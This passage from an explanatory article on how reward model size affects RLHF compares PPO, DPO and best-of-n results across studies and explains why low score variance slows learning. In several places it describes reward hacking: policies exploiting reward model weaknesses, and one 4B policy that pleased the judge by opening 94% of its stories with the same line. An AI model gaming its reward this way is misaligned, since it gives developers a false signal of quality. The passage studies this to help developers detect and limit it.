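| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the 70B reward model scored 12.6 points higher than the 13B model on RewardBench and 4.2 points higher in best-of-16 sampling. However, PPO raised the policy's overall average from 56.8 to 62.2 with the 13B reward model and to 62.8 with the 70B model, a difference of only 0.6 points. Most of that difference came from the GSM8K word problems, where the policy trained with the 70B model scored 5 points higher. The 13B reward model trained on mixed data had the best RewardBench score of the four reward models but led to the worst policy average.

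A second test with an 8B Llama 3 policy gave a similar result. Replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised the overall average from 64.9 to 65.8 and the reasoning score from 57.0 to 60.8. Ivison and colleagues recommend a large reward model but add that developers with limited compute can use the 13B one, which works almost as well.

The choice of training prompts affected how much the larger reward models helped. When PPO used prompts from GSM8K's training set, either 70B reward model led to large gains, and the best policy's score rose from 46% to 62%. With the 13B UltraFeedback model, the policy was worse at mathematics after training on prompts from outside UltraFeedback than after training on UltraFeedback prompts. A larger reward model may therefore be most useful when the policy's prompts differ from those in the preference data.

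*Nemotron-Cascade* compares a wider range of sizes, using reward models from 7B to 72B to train the same 7B policy. The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best Arena Hard score after a correction for style. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was about 3 points higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one, but coding scores differed by less than a point.

The Nemotron team partly compensated for the 7B reward model's errors by changing how the loss was averaged and limiting extreme rewards. With only a weak KL penalty, training had collapsed after about 350 steps. The changes extended training to about 950 steps and raised the Arena Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72B reward model and an 8B policy, training was stable without them. A larger reward model can therefore save some tuning, which partly offsets the extra compute it needs.

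*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports the same split between tasks. In PPO, a 32B reward model led to better results than a 9B one on mathematics, science and coding questions, but the 9B model led to better results on AlignBench, a test of how well chatbots meet users' preferences. The researchers suggest that the larger model may have overfit noise in the preference data. These studies all found clear gains in mathematics, where a program can often check the answer without a reward model, and smaller or less consistent gains elsewhere.

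### Do the gains continue beyond the policy's size?

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their generative reward models read two stories and wrote which was better, rather than giving scores. Some answered directly, and others reasoned first. A policy wrote pairs of stories, the reward model picked the better story in each pair, and DPO trained the policy on those choices. A fixed 32B judge, trained on Reddit votes, then compared the resulting policies and gave them Elo ratings.

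With a 4B policy, the highest rating kept rising as the direct-answer reward models grew past the policy's size:

| Reward model for the 4B policy | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1488 | About 135 points lower |
| 8B | 1549 | 1507 |
| 14B | 1719 | 1451 |

In a fit to all the direct-answer runs, doubling the reward model's size added 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size added 176. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 69% and 73% of comparisons. An 8B policy with a 4B reward model reached a rating of 1736, about the same as the 4B policy with a 14B reward model. If the finished model's running cost doesn't matter, a developer could get a similar rating by enlarging either one.

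With a 4B direct-answer reward model, larger policies reached higher ratings. But with a 4B reward model that reasoned first, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and then declined, while the 4B policy peaked at about step 320. The larger policy may have found the reward model's weaknesses sooner. This result differs from what Gao and colleagues found, but they measured progress by KL divergence instead of training steps, so the results don't directly conflict.

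The ratings are an imperfect measure of writing quality. The 32B judge agreed with Reddit voters on 79% of human-written stories, but nobody checked its judgments of the trained policies' stories against people's. The judge also came from the same model family as the policies and reward models. One of the highly rated 4B policies had learned what the judge preferred, but it began 94% of its stories with the same line, which few readers would want.

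### Why can a more accurate reward model teach more slowly?

The spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that reinforcement learning can be extremely slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to most of the policy's responses, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

The reason is clearest for a simple policy with one adjustable number for each possible response. The learning signal for a response y is:

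signal = (probability of y) × (score of y − average score)

If all likely responses score close to the average, each one gives only a small training signal. The total strength of these signals can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores, so low variance guarantees slow learning.

Suppose a policy writes excellent answers 0.1% of the time, decent ones 20% of the time and poor ones otherwise. The table compares two invented reward models:

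| | Excellent | Decent | Poor | Order of the three | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 | All correct | 0.001 |
| Reward model B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | One pair wrong | 0.040 |

Reward model A is more accurate, but it barely distinguishes decent answers from poor ones, and the policy almost never writes an excellent one. Reward model B wrongly favors decent answers over excellent ones, but its scores vary about 40 times as much as A's. The policy would learn much faster from B at first, but B's mistake would hold it back later.

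The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might clearly separate a small policy's good and bad answers but give nearly equal scores to a stronger policy's answers, which may differ only subtly. So no reward model is best for training every policy, and neither its size nor its benchmark accuracy shows how well it will separate a particular policy's answers.

GRPO partly corrects for this by dividing the scores in each group by their standard deviation. That would enlarge the small difference between a decent and a poor answer under reward model A. But it can't help the policy learn from excellent answers it doesn't sample, and with eight responses per prompt, fewer than 1% of groups would contain one.

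Score variance can't be the only reason accuracy is misleading. In the creative-writing experiments, the reward models only picked the better of two stories and gave the policy no scores. The models that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but those that answered directly led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning reward model also led to a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues suggest that accuracy on human-written stories may not carry over to the stories a policy writes as it changes. They trained the two kinds of reward model with different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

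### Can a small modern reward model train a much larger policy?

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward models have only 0.6B to 8B parameters, yet an 8B one outperformed the previous best open reward model, which has 70B. Size alone is no longer a good guide to benchmark accuracy. But a small reward model that scores well on benchmarks may not work as well for training a 70B policy.

A strong policy may make subtler mistakes than those in the benchmarks, and reinforcement learning keeps changing its responses. The Nemotron team also found that above a score of about 90 on the original RewardBench, higher-scoring reward models did not reliably produce better policies. They suspect that resistance to exploitation matters more at that level.

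A small reward model is safer to use for best-of-n sampling than for PPO. Best-of-n sampling selects from the policy's ordinary responses, so the policy can't gradually adapt to the reward model's errors. Benchmark scores are also a better guide to how well a reward model will work in best-of-n sampling than in PPO.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* provides the most encouraging recent evidence that a reward model can be smaller than its policy in reinforcement learning. Its 7B POLAR reward model raised a 32B policy's average score on 20 benchmarks by about 6 points. However, POLAR relies on reference answers, so a 7B reward model that doesn't use them might not do as well.

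A direct test would train two copies of a 70B policy, one with an 8B reward model and one with a 70B reward model that is equally accurate on the policy's own responses. If both copies improved by the same amount and for the same length of time, developers could safely use the smaller reward model. If the copy trained with the 8B model began exploiting its reward model sooner, that would suggest that size helps prevent exploitation even when accuracy is equal. Until someone runs this test, a developer can have people compare a few hundred pairs of the policy's latest responses during training, and switch to a larger or retrained reward model if the current one starts to agree with their choices less often.
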